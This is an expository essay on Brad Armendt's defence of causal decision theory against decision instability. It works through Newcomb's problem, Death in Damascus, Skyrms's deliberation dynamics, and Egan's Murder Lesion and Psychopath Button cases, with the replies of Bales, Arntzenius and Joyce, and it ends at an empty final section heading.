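# Armendt's defence of causal decision theory in unstable decisions

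## How to apply causal decision theory when no choice is stable

Causal decision theory holds that a rational agent chooses an act with the highest expected utility, and should calculate that utility from beliefs about things the act cannot influence. Philosophers developed it from the 1970s on as a rival to evidential decision theory, which weights an act's outcomes by how likely they are given that the agent performs the act. The two theories agree about most everyday choices.

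In some problems, though, causal decision theory's ranking of the acts keeps changing during deliberation, because the more the agent leans towards any one act, the more evidence the agent has that another would do better. Philosophers call this decision instability. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) asks whether it is a defect in the theory, as critics such as Andy Egan have argued, and how someone who accepts the theory should use it in such problems. He argues that it is not a defect, and that the agent should use their current beliefs to evaluate the acts, re-evaluate them when those beliefs change, and, when it is time to act, choose the one that then ranks highest.

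### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

The version of the theory that Armendt uses comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The expected utility of an act A is

U(A) = Σ pr(K) × u(A, K), summed over the states K.

Here pr(K) is the agent's degree of belief that K is the true state, and u(A, K) is how good things would be for the agent if he or she did A in that state. A state is a way the world might be, outside the agent's causal influence, that fixes what each act would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. He is wrong to treat passing and failing as states, because studying affects which of them happens.

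Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem. An agent may take a closed box alone, or the closed box together with a clear one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted both. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, calculates that if the predictor is right 90% of the time, the evidential values are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. The causal formula uses the same probability p that the million is there for both acts, because the agent's choice cannot change what the predictor has done. One box is then worth $1,000,000 × p and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so causal decision theorists take both.

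Since the answer does not depend on p, it cannot shift as the agent's opinion of the predictor shifts. Other problems lack that protection.

### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper (1978). *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, one of the founding papers of the theory, adapts an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then recovers and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides through the night to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. When the man protests that he thought Death would be looking in Damascus, Death replies that he had been surprised to see the man there because he already knew they would meet in Aleppo.

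Gibbard and Harper then turn the story into a decision problem. Death works from an appointment book drawn up weeks ago from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book correctly gives the city he will be in. He knows all this, and he would take being in either city as strong evidence that the book lists him in that city.

The man can't change the book now, so there are two possible states, one in which it lists Aleppo and one in which it lists Damascus. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0. Going to Aleppo saves him if the book lists Damascus, so U(Aleppo) is his degree of belief that Death will be in Damascus. Likewise, U(Damascus) is his degree of belief that Death will be in Aleppo. He should go wherever he thinks Death is less likely to be. If he starts out 66% confident that Death will be in Damascus, U(Aleppo) is 0.66 and U(Damascus) is 0.34.

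But suppose he decides on Aleppo and the predictions are 90% accurate whichever city he ends up in. His decision is evidence about the book, so he becomes 90% confident that Death will be in Aleppo. U(Aleppo) is then 0.1 and U(Damascus) is 0.9. If he changes his mind and decides to stay in Damascus, the two values swap.

Decision theorists describe this by saying that neither act is ratifiable. An act is ratifiable when it still has the highest causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the condition as U(A || A) ≥ U(B || A) for every alternative B, where the term after the bars is the act the agent supposes himself to have settled on. For Aleppo the condition would require 0.1 to be at least 0.9, and for Damascus it fails by the same margin. Taking both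 boxes in Newcomb's problem passes easily, because it stays $1,000 ahead however sure the agent is of taking them. (The man might do better to toss a coin, if Death could not foresee the result; for now, assume that he has only the two cities to choose from.)

The evidential theory produces no such instability. It gives each city a value of 0.1, the man's chance of surviving given that he goes there, so he is indifferent from the start. The instability arises because the causal theorist uses the man's present opinion about the book, which changes when he learns something about himself.

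### Deliberation dynamics

So far the man has lurched from one firm decision to another. People more often lean, by degrees. Skyrms built a model of this, which he calls deliberation dynamics; according to Harper, in *Dynamic Deliberation*, it began in 1982 as a comparison between deliberating by the evidential theory and deliberating by the causal one. The agent in the model has degrees of belief about his own acts as well as about the world. Call his degree of belief that he will perform an act its act probability. Deliberation then runs in a loop:

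1. He evaluates each act with the formula above, using his current beliefs about the states.
2. He compares the acts, and raises the act probability of those that look good and lowers it for those that look bad.
3. He revises his beliefs about the states to fit. In Death in Damascus, his new probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.9 times the probability that he will go there, plus 0.1 times the probability that he will stay.
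4. He goes back to the beginning with the new beliefs.

No news comes in from outside. Everything the man learns in the loop he learns from watching himself deliberate.

Step 2 does not specify how far the act probabilities should move, and many rules would work. Armendt, like Skyrms, is interested in rules that *seek the good*. These rules compare each act with the agent's current overall expectation, which is the average of the acts' utilities weighted by their probabilities. This average is how well the agent expects to do, given his current leanings. A rule seeks the good if it raises an act's probability only when the act looks better than the average, and if it raises the total probability of all the acts that do. When there are only two acts, the better one is above the average unless they tie or the agent is already certain of doing it.

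One rule of this kind, which Joyce gives as his example, is

new pr(A) = pr(A) × U(A) / (current overall expectation).

An act that looks 20% better than the average gains 20% in probability. The rule only makes sense on a scale without negative utilities, as Ghosh notes in an appendix to Harper's *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (2022), so it is convenient to set the worst outcome at zero. Death in Damascus already has such a scale. Suppose the man begins with a probability of 0.30 that he will go to Aleppo:

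| Round | pr(he goes to Aleppo) | pr(Death is in Aleppo) | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | Overall expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.436 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.497 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.500 |

In the first round Aleppo looks much better than Damascus, and the rule multiplies his 0.30 probability of going there by 0.66/0.436 to get about 0.45. He then thinks Death is somewhat more likely to be in Aleppo than before, so Aleppo loses most of its advantage. The next step is smaller, to 0.49, and the one after it is smaller again. His probability approaches 0.50, where he thinks the book is equally likely to name either city and has no reason to prefer one.

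This state of belief is an equilibrium, meaning that further reflection does not change it. Because the acts are tied, a rule that seeks the good gives the man no reason to change his beliefs, and while his beliefs stay the same he has no reason to revise his evaluations. If he acts from equilibrium he must *pick*, which means using a tie-break rather than a reason that favours one of the cities. Armendt does not think the man has to reach equilibrium before the theory applies to him.

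The choice of zero point on the utility scale affects how fast the man's probabilities change. If one adds 1 to every utility, the same rule moves him from 0.30 only to about 0.35 in the first round, because a given difference between the acts is now a smaller proportion of the whole. He still moves towards 0.50. A man who starts out certain that he will go to Aleppo stays certain, because the rule only multiplies probabilities and so leaves the zero probability of staying in Damascus at zero. This happens even though Damascus looks nine times as good to him, so the model is best kept for agents who begin with at least a little doubt.

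Seeking the good does not guarantee that an agent settles down. For example, an agent might respond to every comparison by becoming 99% sure of doing whatever looks better. Starting from the same 0.30, he jumps to 0.99 for Aleppo. He then thinks it 89% likely that Death is in Aleppo, so he jumps to 0.99 for Damascus, then back again, for as long as he deliberates. Each move is towards the act that looks better at the time, but it overshoots the point of balance. More moderate rules can also fail to settle. When Ghosh applied a rule from John Nash's work on games to a version of one of Egan's problems, the act probability ended up alternating between about 0.07 and 0.86.

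In appendices to the same chapter, Skyrms works out when agents do reach the point of balance. If beliefs change smoothly over time, any well-behaved rule that seeks the good leads there in a problem shaped like Death in Damascus. This is because, on either side of that point, the better act pulls the agent back towards it, so his distance from it can only shrink. For agents who move in jumps, Skyrms adds a little memory. When such an agent notices that he has gone round in a circle, he cuts the size of his moves by a fixed fraction, and he cuts them again after each further circle. He converges whatever fraction he uses. In Skyrms's example, the acts tie at 0.8, and the agent starts at 0.5 and always heads straight for whichever act looks best. He goes to 1, then to 0, and notices the circle. He then moves only half way each time, to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. By then he has crossed 0.8 again,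 so he starts moving a quarter of the way.

These results are for problems with two acts and two states. Armendt warns that with more options deliberation can be more complicated, and a stable equilibrium may not exist for a given rule. In the model of Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent grows steadily more confident that they will take both boxes and that the closed one is empty, and neither belief makes taking one box look any better.

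### When the two cities are not alike

The split in Death in Damascus is even only because the case is symmetric. Armendt mentions a variant, which he credits to Reed Richter, in which travelling makes the outcome worse. Suppose survival is now worth 10 and death 0, and the journey to Aleppo subtracts 1 whether or not the traveller survives.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
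| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 9 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |

If q is the man's probability that Death is in Aleppo, then U(Aleppo) = 9 − 10q and U(Damascus) = 10q, and the two are equal when q is 0.45. By step 3 of the loop, with 90% accuracy, q is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the probability that he goes to Aleppo. So q is 0.45 when the probability that he goes there is 0.35/0.8, or 0.4375.

At this equilibrium both acts have a utility of 4.5. Staying offers a 45% chance of survival, and going offers a 55% chance, less the cost of the camel. The man sees no advantage in either act, but he thinks he is more likely to stay. If one adds 1 to each utility so that the lowest is zero, the rule moves his probability of going towards equilibrium from 0.30 to roughly 0.39, then 0.42, then 0.43.

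The gap can be much wider than this. Armendt's other way of breaking the symmetry is to make the book more reliable about one city than about the other. If the utilities are again 1 and 0 with no travel cost, and the predictions are 90% accurate if the man goes to Aleppo but only 60% accurate if he stays, the acts have equal utility when he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either place. For that he has to be 80% sure of staying, so acts with equal utility need not be equally probable.

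Joyce suggests that the 80%, the probability of staying in Damascus in equilibrium, measures how strongly the agent's motives incline him towards staying once he has taken everything into account. It is no sign that staying is better, because an act's utility is what measures how choiceworthy it is, given what the agent believes. He can therefore lean towards Damascus and still be right to think that he would lose nothing by going to Aleppo.

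The strength of the leaning depends on an assumption in step 3, which holds fixed how likely each state is given each act. Joyce calls this free updating. One could instead hold fixed how likely each act is given each state, because a man's inclinations give him no reason to doubt the statistics about people like himself. If nine in ten of those whom the book places in a city go there, the acts in the travel-cost case still tie at q = 0.45, but the probability of going to Aleppo is then 0.46 instead of 0.4375. Joyce prefers this constrained method for one of Egan's problems, though he admits that he has no principled argument against the free one.

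### Act probabilities and Armendt's earlier work

Some philosophers would reject the model because it assigns probabilities to the agent's own acts. Levi argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that an agent should not assign probabilities to the options he is deciding between. The philosopher James Joyce replies in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002) that causal decision theory doesn't force an agent to predict his own acts, though he may sensibly do so. This reply protects the expected utility formula, which contains no act probabilities. Deliberation dynamics does need them, so anyone who sides with Levi will have to describe instability in some other way, perhaps by what the man would believe if he had decided.

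Armendt had long worked on the foundations of causal decision theory before he turned to unstable decisions. His 1986 paper proves a representation theorem for Skyrms's version of the theory, and he published on the same theme again in 1988. Such a theorem shows that any preferences meeting certain conditions fit the theory's formula, for some assignment of probabilities and utilities. In Armendt's theorem the probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities once a zero and a unit are chosen. He built it on formal results of Peter Fishburn's to put the causal theory on an equal footing with rivals that already had such a foundation. The theorem concerns an agent's preferences at a given time. Armendt again relies on Skyrms for a model of how those preferences should change during deliberation, and for the idea of seeking the good.

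His view of instability also predates Egan's challenge by almost twenty years. In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) he considers a problem from Ellery Eells and William Harper with three acts, A, B and C, and an accurate predictor who has forecast only whether the agent will choose C. If the forecast was C, A pays 5, B pays 2 and C pays 4. If it was not, A pays 1, B pays 3 and C pays 2. Only B is ratifiable, because someone who decides on A will expect that the predictor did not forecast C and will prefer B, while someone who decides on C will expect that the predictor did forecast it and will prefer A. But the act with the highest expected utility depends on the agent's initial probability that the forecast was C. It is B if that probability is below one third, C if it is between one third and one half, and A if it is above one half.

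Eells and Harper thought B was the right choice and that the causal theory needed an extra principle to recommend it. Armendt disagreed. He argued that an agent whose beliefs favour A should choose A, and that an agent who learns something from his own deliberation should apply the theory again using what he has learned. Two agents may choose differently because only one of them has paid attention to his own deliberation, but Armendt saw "no flaw" in the theory on that account.

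## Testing Egan's counterexample: Murder Lesion and the Simple Response

Eells and Harper wanted causal decision theorists to add a principle to their theory, but Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, argues that they should give up the theory. He had accepted it himself, and he had no replacement when he wrote the paper, which the *Philosophical Review* published in 2007.

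### Murder Lesion

Egan starts with a case that he thinks the causal theory gets right. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. In her world smoking does not cause cancer, but some people have a condition that tends to cause both smoking and cancer. She would rather smoke whether or not she is going to get cancer. On the evidential theory, she should not smoke, because smoking would be a sign that she has the condition. On the causal theory, she should smoke, for the same reason that she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

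In Murder Lesion, the hidden condition also affects whether the act succeeds. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. She has trained for this and thinks that if she shot, she would very likely hit him. She is also fairly confident that she won't shoot. But she knows of a brain lesion that tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it and miss. Armendt uses Egan's payoffs: 10 if she shoots and hits, −10 if she shoots and misses (Alfred always finds out), and 0 if she refrains. The question is which option would best serve Mary's aims, leaving aside the morality of murder.

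Egan does not give exact probabilities, so the ones that follow are only illustrative. Suppose the lesion has a probability of 0.8 given that Mary shoots and 0.2 given that she refrains, and that she misses if and only if she has it. Then

pr(lesion) = 0.2 + 0.6 × pr(she shoots), and U(shoot) = 10 − 20 × pr(lesion).

If Mary starts out 20% confident that she will shoot, the lesion has a probability of 0.32 and shooting is worth 3.6. Refraining is always worth 0, so she should shoot. If she becomes 90% confident that she will shoot, the lesion has a probability of 0.74 and shooting is worth −4.8, so she should refrain. The two acts have equal value when she is 50% confident that she will shoot.

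### Egan's argument

Egan's argument has three premises:

1. The correct theory of rational choice never endorses an irrational act.
2. It is irrational for Mary to shoot.
3. Causal decision theory endorses shooting.

It follows that causal decision theory is not the correct theory.

Egan relies mainly on intuition to support the claim that shooting is irrational. He asks readers to set their theories aside and imagine themselves in Mary's position. He also offers the general principle that someone with two options should not choose the one they "confidently expect will cause the worse outcome". He allows exceptions where an unlikely good outcome would be good enough to justify the risk, but he doesn't think Mary's case is one of them.

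He supports the third premise by saying that, on this theory, we should do whatever has the best expected outcome while holding fixed our initial views about what our acts would cause. Mary's initial view is that she would hit. The theory therefore leaves out what her shooting would reveal about her aim, just as it leaves out what Susan's smoking would reveal about her health. This does Susan no harm, because smoking is better for her whether or not she has the condition. But if Mary shoots, the lesion determines whether she gets the best outcome or the worst.

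### The Simple Response

Armendt begins his reply, which he calls the Simple Response, by pointing out that causal decision theory evaluates acts by agents' current beliefs, not their initial ones, so its recommendations change when those beliefs change. Mary should shoot while she is 68% confident that she would hit. If she then notices that she is about to shoot, she should lose much of that confidence, and the theory will recommend that she refrain.

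On this account, Egan takes advice that was right for Mary's early beliefs and judges it by her later ones. Shooting seems irrational because we imagine Mary expecting to miss, but the theory endorsed it when she expected to hit. With these payoffs, the theory never recommends shooting while she thinks a miss is more likely than a hit.

Armendt also objects that Egan's intuition depends on deliberating a little and then stopping. Mary leans towards shooting, infers that she probably has the lesion, and concludes that she should refrain. If she keeps deliberating, she will notice that she now expects to refrain. That is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, so shooting looks better again. Egan gives no reason why she should stop just when refraining looks better.

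The theory's advice therefore depends on where she stops:

| Mary's beliefs when she stops | pr(she shoots) | pr(lesion) | U(shoot) | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial beliefs | 0.20 | 0.32 | 3.6 | Shoot |
| She has become confident that she will shoot | 0.90 | 0.74 | −4.8 | Refrain |
| She has become confident that she will refrain | 0.10 | 0.26 | 4.8 | Shoot |
| She has reached equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Pick either |

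Armendt thinks each piece of advice is correct for the beliefs it is based on. When Mary's deliberation ends, either because she has reached equilibrium or because she has run out of time, she should follow the advice that fits her beliefs at that point. So he does not think the theory requires the same act of everyone in her position.

Armendt's complaint about Egan's use of early beliefs may be a little unfair. Egan explains that the formula makes an agent evaluate every act using the same beliefs about what causes what. That correctly describes causal decision theory, and it doesn't imply that the beliefs stay the same over time. Armendt himself points out that Egan states the principle correctly later in the paper. Egan could therefore drop the word "initial" and object only to what the theory says about a Mary who acts on the beliefs she starts with.

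### Should Mary ever shoot?

Armendt accepts that Mary should shoot if she has her initial beliefs and deliberates no further. Someone who shares Egan's intuition may think he has conceded the whole argument.

Mary is 68% confident that she would hit if she shot, and a hit is as good for her as a miss is bad. If a doctor had scanned her brain and put the chance of a lesion at 32%, shooting would be an ordinary favourable gamble. Her actual position is odd because she gets the 32% partly from her belief that she probably won't shoot. It is hard to imagine someone pulling the trigger while still thinking it only 20% likely that she will. We naturally picture her making up her mind and noticing that she has, and Armendt agrees that a Mary who has noticed this should refrain. The Mary he says should shoot would have to act so quickly, or with so little attention to herself, that she learned nothing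 from her own decision. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, remarks that arguments of this kind touch on an easily overlooked connection between rational choice and rational belief.

Egan's general principle does not settle the matter in his favour either. With her initial beliefs, Mary expects to hit, so she does not confidently expect shooting to cause the worse outcome. The principle condemns shooting only if it concerns what she would expect on the supposition that she shoots. But then it also condemns refraining, because on the supposition that she refrains, she is 80% confident that a shot would have hit, and so that refraining causes the worse outcome. This doesn't depend on the illustrative numbers. If Mary thinks a hit more likely than a miss overall, but less likely than a miss on the supposition that she shoots, she must think it more likely than a miss on the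 supposition that she refrains.

So Armendt has to concede that it can be rational for a hurried or inattentive Mary to shoot, but this is a smaller concession than it first appears. A critic might reasonably reply that she ought to have paid attention if she would have lost nothing by it, but that gives her no reason to stop deliberating as soon as refraining looks better.

### Why shooting seems irrational

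Armendt must still explain why so many people think that Mary should refrain. His explanation is that they have taken one step of deliberation without realising it. The story prompts them to infer from Mary's shooting that she has the lesion, and they then judge the act by what she would believe after drawing that inference.

Joyce (2012), in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory*, suggests instead that framing and loss aversion may be responsible. People tend to mind a loss more than they welcome a gain of the same size, and how a choice is described affects which outcomes they count as losses. In Mary's story, refraining is the status quo and a missed shot is a disaster. Armendt grants that Joyce could be right, but he prefers his own explanation because Egan emphasises what Mary comes to expect and says much less about how much she dreads missing.

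One could try to separate the two explanations by adding 10 to each payoff, so that Mary gets 20 for a hit, 0 for a miss and 10 for refraining. The theory's advice would be the same at every point. If loss aversion is responsible, shooting should seem less foolish when the worst result is merely to win nothing. If Armendt is right, it should seem about as foolish as before, but less so to people who have been led through the further step in which Mary expects to refrain and regains confidence in her aim. Both could be partly right. Armendt would like the examples to be more varied in any case, with prizes and penalties of different sizes in place of all the killing. (He adds that people who use causal decision theory are no more prone to murder than anyone else.)

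He also considers whether people are simply uneasy about advice that keeps changing. That would not explain why they favour refraining in particular.

The Simple Response does not depend entirely on Armendt's psychological explanation of the intuition. Even if that explanation were wrong, it would still be a mistake to criticize causal decision theory for advice based on beliefs Mary no longer holds. But Armendt would then have less reason to dismiss the intuition about a Mary who acts on her initial beliefs.

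### The Psychopath Button

Egan knew that some people did not share his intuition about Mary. In a footnote he says that nearly everyone shares his intuition about another of his cases, the Psychopath Button, and that he needs only one successful counterexample. In that case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live in a world with psychopaths than die. Egan thinks that Paul should not press the button and that causal decision theory implies that he should.

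Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, gives numbers for a version with androids in place of psychopaths. Lil can press a button that permanently deactivates every android. She is 99% confident that she is human, but she thinks that only an android would be likely to press. Getting rid of the androids is worth 5 to her and dying is worth −100, so pressing is worth 5 if she is human and −95 if she is an android. At first, pressing has an expected utility of 4. Once she has decided to press, she is 99% confident that she is an android, and the expected utility of pressing falls to −94.

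The two sides of this problem are much less evenly matched than in Murder Lesion. Pressing is better only while Lil is more than 95% confident that she is human. Her beliefs also change drastically after one step, and the possible loss is nineteen times the possible gain. Both Armendt and Joyce would therefore expect people to agree more about the button, so that agreement doesn't favour either explanation.

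The model of deliberation suggests another reason why pressing seems irrational. Suppose Lil would be 99% confident that she was an android if she pressed, and only 0.1% confident if she refrained. The acts then tie when she thinks she is about 5% likely to press. At that point she is nearly certain to refrain, even though neither act seems better to her. Someone who correctly predicts that a sensible person would almost always refrain could easily conclude that pressing is irrational.

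MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, thinks we can make rational sense of people's different reactions to Susan's case and the Psychopath Button if decision theory should allow for uncertainty about which decision theory is right. Bales's numbers show how this might work. Pressing is worth 4 by Lil's initial causal calculation, but −94 by the evidential one, which uses the probability that she is an android given that she presses. If she were 95% confident in the causal theory and 5% confident in the evidential one, and could put the two values on a single scale, pressing would be worth −0.9. She would then have a reason to refrain even if the causal theory were true.

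Armendt means the Simple Response to cover cases like these, so he has to say that Lil should press if she has her initial beliefs and deliberates no further. This is harder to accept than his verdict about Mary, since Lil would be pressing while staking her life on the belief that she is not the sort of person who presses. But the defence is the same. An agent who really is 99% sure that she is human is taking a small risk for a worthwhile gain, and one who has noticed what her decision implies should no longer be that sure.

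Egan's paper also contains a harder case for the reply. An infallible oracle predicts that you will be bitten by a rabid dog. Egan says you should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes rather than waste time poisoning the neighbours' dogs. But if you don't expect to poison them, you may believe that poisoning would work if you tried, and he thinks the causal theory would then recommend it. Armendt can say that the advice will change once you expect to try, because you will then conclude that the attempt will fail. But when you go back to planning on the vaccine, poisoning will look promising again, and this further step is harder to take seriously than Mary's because you knew from the beginning that any attempt you actually made would fail.

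### Other replies to Egan

Arif Ahmed rejects Egan's argument even though he is a leading defender of the rival evidential theory. In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that Egan's cases give no reason to reject the causal theory beyond any that Newcomb's problem already gives. In *Push the Button*, Ahmed (2012) goes further, arguing that if intuition is right about a case like Egan's, then in some other case people's preferences must violate transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. He finds that untenable and concludes that causal decision theory survives.

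The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts Ahmed's objection differently, saying that if Egan's analysis is extended to certain other problems, every option is irrational. Death in Damascus shows how that could happen. Whichever city the man decides on, he will confidently expect his decision to kill him, so the reasoning that rules out shooting also rules out both cities. Egan could accept that some people have no rational option, but the same reasoning rules out refraining in Murder Lesion, and Egan thinks Mary ought to refrain.

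Other philosophers have trusted the intuition and looked for a theory that fits it. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, finds Egan's counterexamples compelling and proposes a theory meant to accommodate them while staying as close as possible to causal decision theory. If Armendt has explained the intuition correctly, there is less reason to want such a theory. Like Armendt, Timothy Luke Williamson defends causal decision theory, in *Causal Decision Theory Is Safe from Psychopaths* (2021).

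Bales thinks causal decision theorists can reach the intuitive answer without changing their formula. He concedes more to Egan than Armendt does, because he accepts that the objection succeeds if the theory's options are acts. But he thinks it is natural to suppose that the options are intentions. An intention settles what someone will do by default, but they can reconsider it before acting.

Suppose Lil forms the intention to press. She then becomes almost certain that she is an android, so her life is at stake and she should reconsider. Keeping the intention is worth −94 and dropping it is worth 0, so she now intends to refrain. She then becomes confident again that she is human, but Bales says she should not reconsider a second time. She thought her life depended on her new intention when she formed it, and now she seems to lose only a chance to get rid of the androids by keeping it. Bales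 says people should reconsider an intention when much more seems to be at stake than when they formed it, and should not reconsider when much less does. If the stakes are similar, they may do either.

He compares this with a man who resolves not to drive home if he drinks, and who should keep to his resolution even if the danger seems exaggerated after a few beers. If Lil is rational and foresees all this, she won't form an intention to press in the first place, because she knows that she would change her mind and the little effort it took would gain her nothing.

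Bales therefore supplies what Armendt says Egan's argument lacks, a reason for deliberation to stop at refraining. That reason depends on his view of intentions, and on treating reconsideration as a matter of good habits to which the theory's formula does not apply. It also depends on the stakes being lopsided, which they are not in Murder Lesion with Armendt's payoffs. Suppose that Mary decided to shoot, changed her mind, and now intends to refrain. On the illustrative probabilities, when she changed her mind she thought shooting would be worse than refraining by 6 on average. Now that she expects to refrain, she thinks refraining is worse by the same amount. Bales's rule lets her reconsider or not, so she could rationally end up shooting or refraining, much as Armendt says.

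## When to stop deliberating: Armendt, Arntzenius and Joyce

According to the Simple Response, Mary can stop deliberating at any point and do what looks best to her then. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, who also use Skyrms's model of deliberation to answer Egan, are stricter. Arntzenius thinks a rational agent is always in equilibrium. Joyce thinks agents must keep reflecting until they reach equilibrium, provided they lose nothing by reflecting. Armendt calls each requirement an "adornment" to causal decision theory and thinks the theory works without either.

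Armendt, Arntzenius and Joyce agree that people who deliberate to equilibrium in Death in Damascus or Murder Lesion will find both acts equally good and may do either. They disagree about people who act before reaching equilibrium.

### Arntzenius's deliberational decision theory

Arntzenius (2008) holds that rational people should never be able to foresee that they will regret a decision. The man in Death in Damascus breaks this rule whichever city he chooses, but someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem does not. Arntzenius concludes that unstable problems reveal a fault in causal decision theory. He repairs it by requiring an agent's beliefs to be in equilibrium when deliberation ends, and calls the result deliberational decision theory.

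To avoid regret, the man needs an option besides the two cities. Game theorists allow mixed acts, in which a player does one thing with a certain probability and another otherwise. Arntzenius tentatively identifies a mixed act with a state of belief, so the man doesn't need to toss a coin to perform one. If he acts while he is 50% confident that he will go to Aleppo and 50% confident that he will stay, he has performed the half-and-half mixture. If the journey costs him something, as in Richter's variant, the mixture gives staying the higher probability.

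Arntzenius does not think a rational person has to work towards this state step by step. He regards the model of deliberation as a crutch that helps us see that an equilibrium exists, and he asks how an ideally rational person could ever have had the wrong beliefs. Armendt sees nothing wrong with beliefs outside equilibrium, and thinks causal decision theory gives correct advice to people who have them.

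Arntzenius's theory evaluates people's beliefs about what they will do, and he admits that it is odd for a decision theory not to evaluate the acts themselves. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, thinks this is not enough, because a decision theory should connect what agents believe and want with how they behave.

Plommer (2015) raises a further problem in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, arguing that Arntzenius miscalculates the value of a mixed act. Plommer illustrates the mistake with a bet about two pets. You are about to receive two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are both cats or both dogs, depending on a coin toss. You must bet $100 that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. A bet on either species would be fair by itself, but this arrangement guarantees that you lose. You cannot just average the values of the two bets, because which one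 you make depends on the fact you are betting about.

The same thing can happen in the Damascus case. Schwarz points out that if Death can foresee which city the man will end up in, the man is certain to die if he stays undecided. While he is undecided, going straight to either city seems to offer him a 50% chance of survival, so it looks better than staying undecided. The mixed act then does not protect him from regret.

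### Joyce's blackjack player

In *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce reaches a similar conclusion without amending the theory. He imagines a blackjack player who has looked at only one of her two cards, a seven. She knows that she should take another card if hers total 16 or less, and stand if they total 17 or more. She calculates a 40% chance that they total at least 17, so taking a card has the higher expected payoff. Her calculation is correct, but she would be foolish to act on it when she could look at her other card for free.

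Joyce uses the example to separate two principles. Under *Current Evaluation*, you should evaluate each act by its causal expected utility, using your present beliefs. Under *Full Information*, you should act on that evaluation only if your beliefs take account of all the free evidence about what your acts would cause. The blackjack player satisfies the first principle but violates the second. Joyce thinks Egan wrongly assumes that causal decision theorists must always act on their current evaluation.

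In Joyce's version of Murder Lesion, a citizen has a gun aimed at a despot. In her population, 20% of people have the lesion. Of these, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Only 10% of the others can, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and refraining 0.

She starts 20% confident that she has the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Her initial probability of shooting is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. But she believes she is free to do what she thinks best, so once she notices that shooting looks better, she has reason to raise her probability of shooting, and with it her probability of having the lesion. Like the hidden card, her preference for shooting is readily available evidence about what a shot would do, and she has not used it yet.

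She runs out of such evidence only when the acts tie. Shooting is worth 10 − 40 × pr(lesion), so the acts tie when the probability of the lesion is 0.25. If she holds fixed the probability of the lesion given each act, she is then about 32% confident that she will shoot. The table uses the update rule from Joyce's paper.

| The citizen's beliefs | pr(she shoots) | pr(lesion) | U(shoot) |
|---|---|---|---|
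| At the start | 0.24 | 0.20 | 2 |
| After ten rounds of deliberation | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| In equilibrium | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0 |
| If she then decides to shoot | 1 | 0.67 | −16.7 |
| If she then decides to refrain | 0 | 0.05 | 7.9 |

The argument depends on her preference being evidence about the lesion. Joyce also imagines a device in her brain that has a 20% chance of giving her the lesion at the moment she chooses. Her leanings would then be no evidence about the lesion, so shooting would still be worth 2 however long she reflected, and Joyce says she should shoot.

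### Can it be rational to do what you will regret?

The last two rows of the table show that the citizen will regret either choice. If she decides to shoot, she will think she has probably lost 30. If she decides to refrain, she will think she has probably passed up an easy shot. Arntzenius would count this against both acts, but Joyce thinks the citizen may choose either.

He grants that foreseeing regret is usually a reason not to do something. If an expert tells you that you will be sorry the moment you bite into a certain pepper, you learn something about the pepper, and eating it immediately looks worse to you. But the citizen in equilibrium has already allowed for her regrets in her present evaluation. She thinks there is a 32% chance that she will decide to shoot, after which shooting would look worth −16.7, and a 68% chance that she will decide to refrain, after which shooting would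 look worth 7.9. Weighted by those chances, the two values average to 0, which is her present value for shooting. If she lowered that value because she would regret shooting, she would be counting the same consideration twice.

She also has reason not to trust her future regrets completely. She will be right to regret shooting only if she has the lesion, which she now thinks is 25% likely, and right to regret refraining only if she lacks it, which she thinks is 75% likely. She loses 30 if she wrongly shoots and 10 if she wrongly refrains, so her expected loss is 7.5 either way.

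Joyce holds to this even when the lesion is an almost perfect guide to what people do. Suppose that 99.9% of people with the lesion shoot, and 0.1% of people without it do. If the citizen reaches equilibrium and then decides to shoot, she becomes about 99.7% confident that she will miss. Many people will find it incredible that she may rationally shoot. Joyce replies that those who refrain almost always pass up a shot that would have hit, and that in equilibrium the risk of shooting balances the lost opportunity of refraining.

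Armendt sides with Joyce against Arntzenius. No pure act in these problems is immune to regret, and he thinks an act's expected utility already captures what makes it rational. He goes further than Joyce by also accepting foreseeable regret in people who stop deliberating before equilibrium.

### The cost of reaching equilibrium

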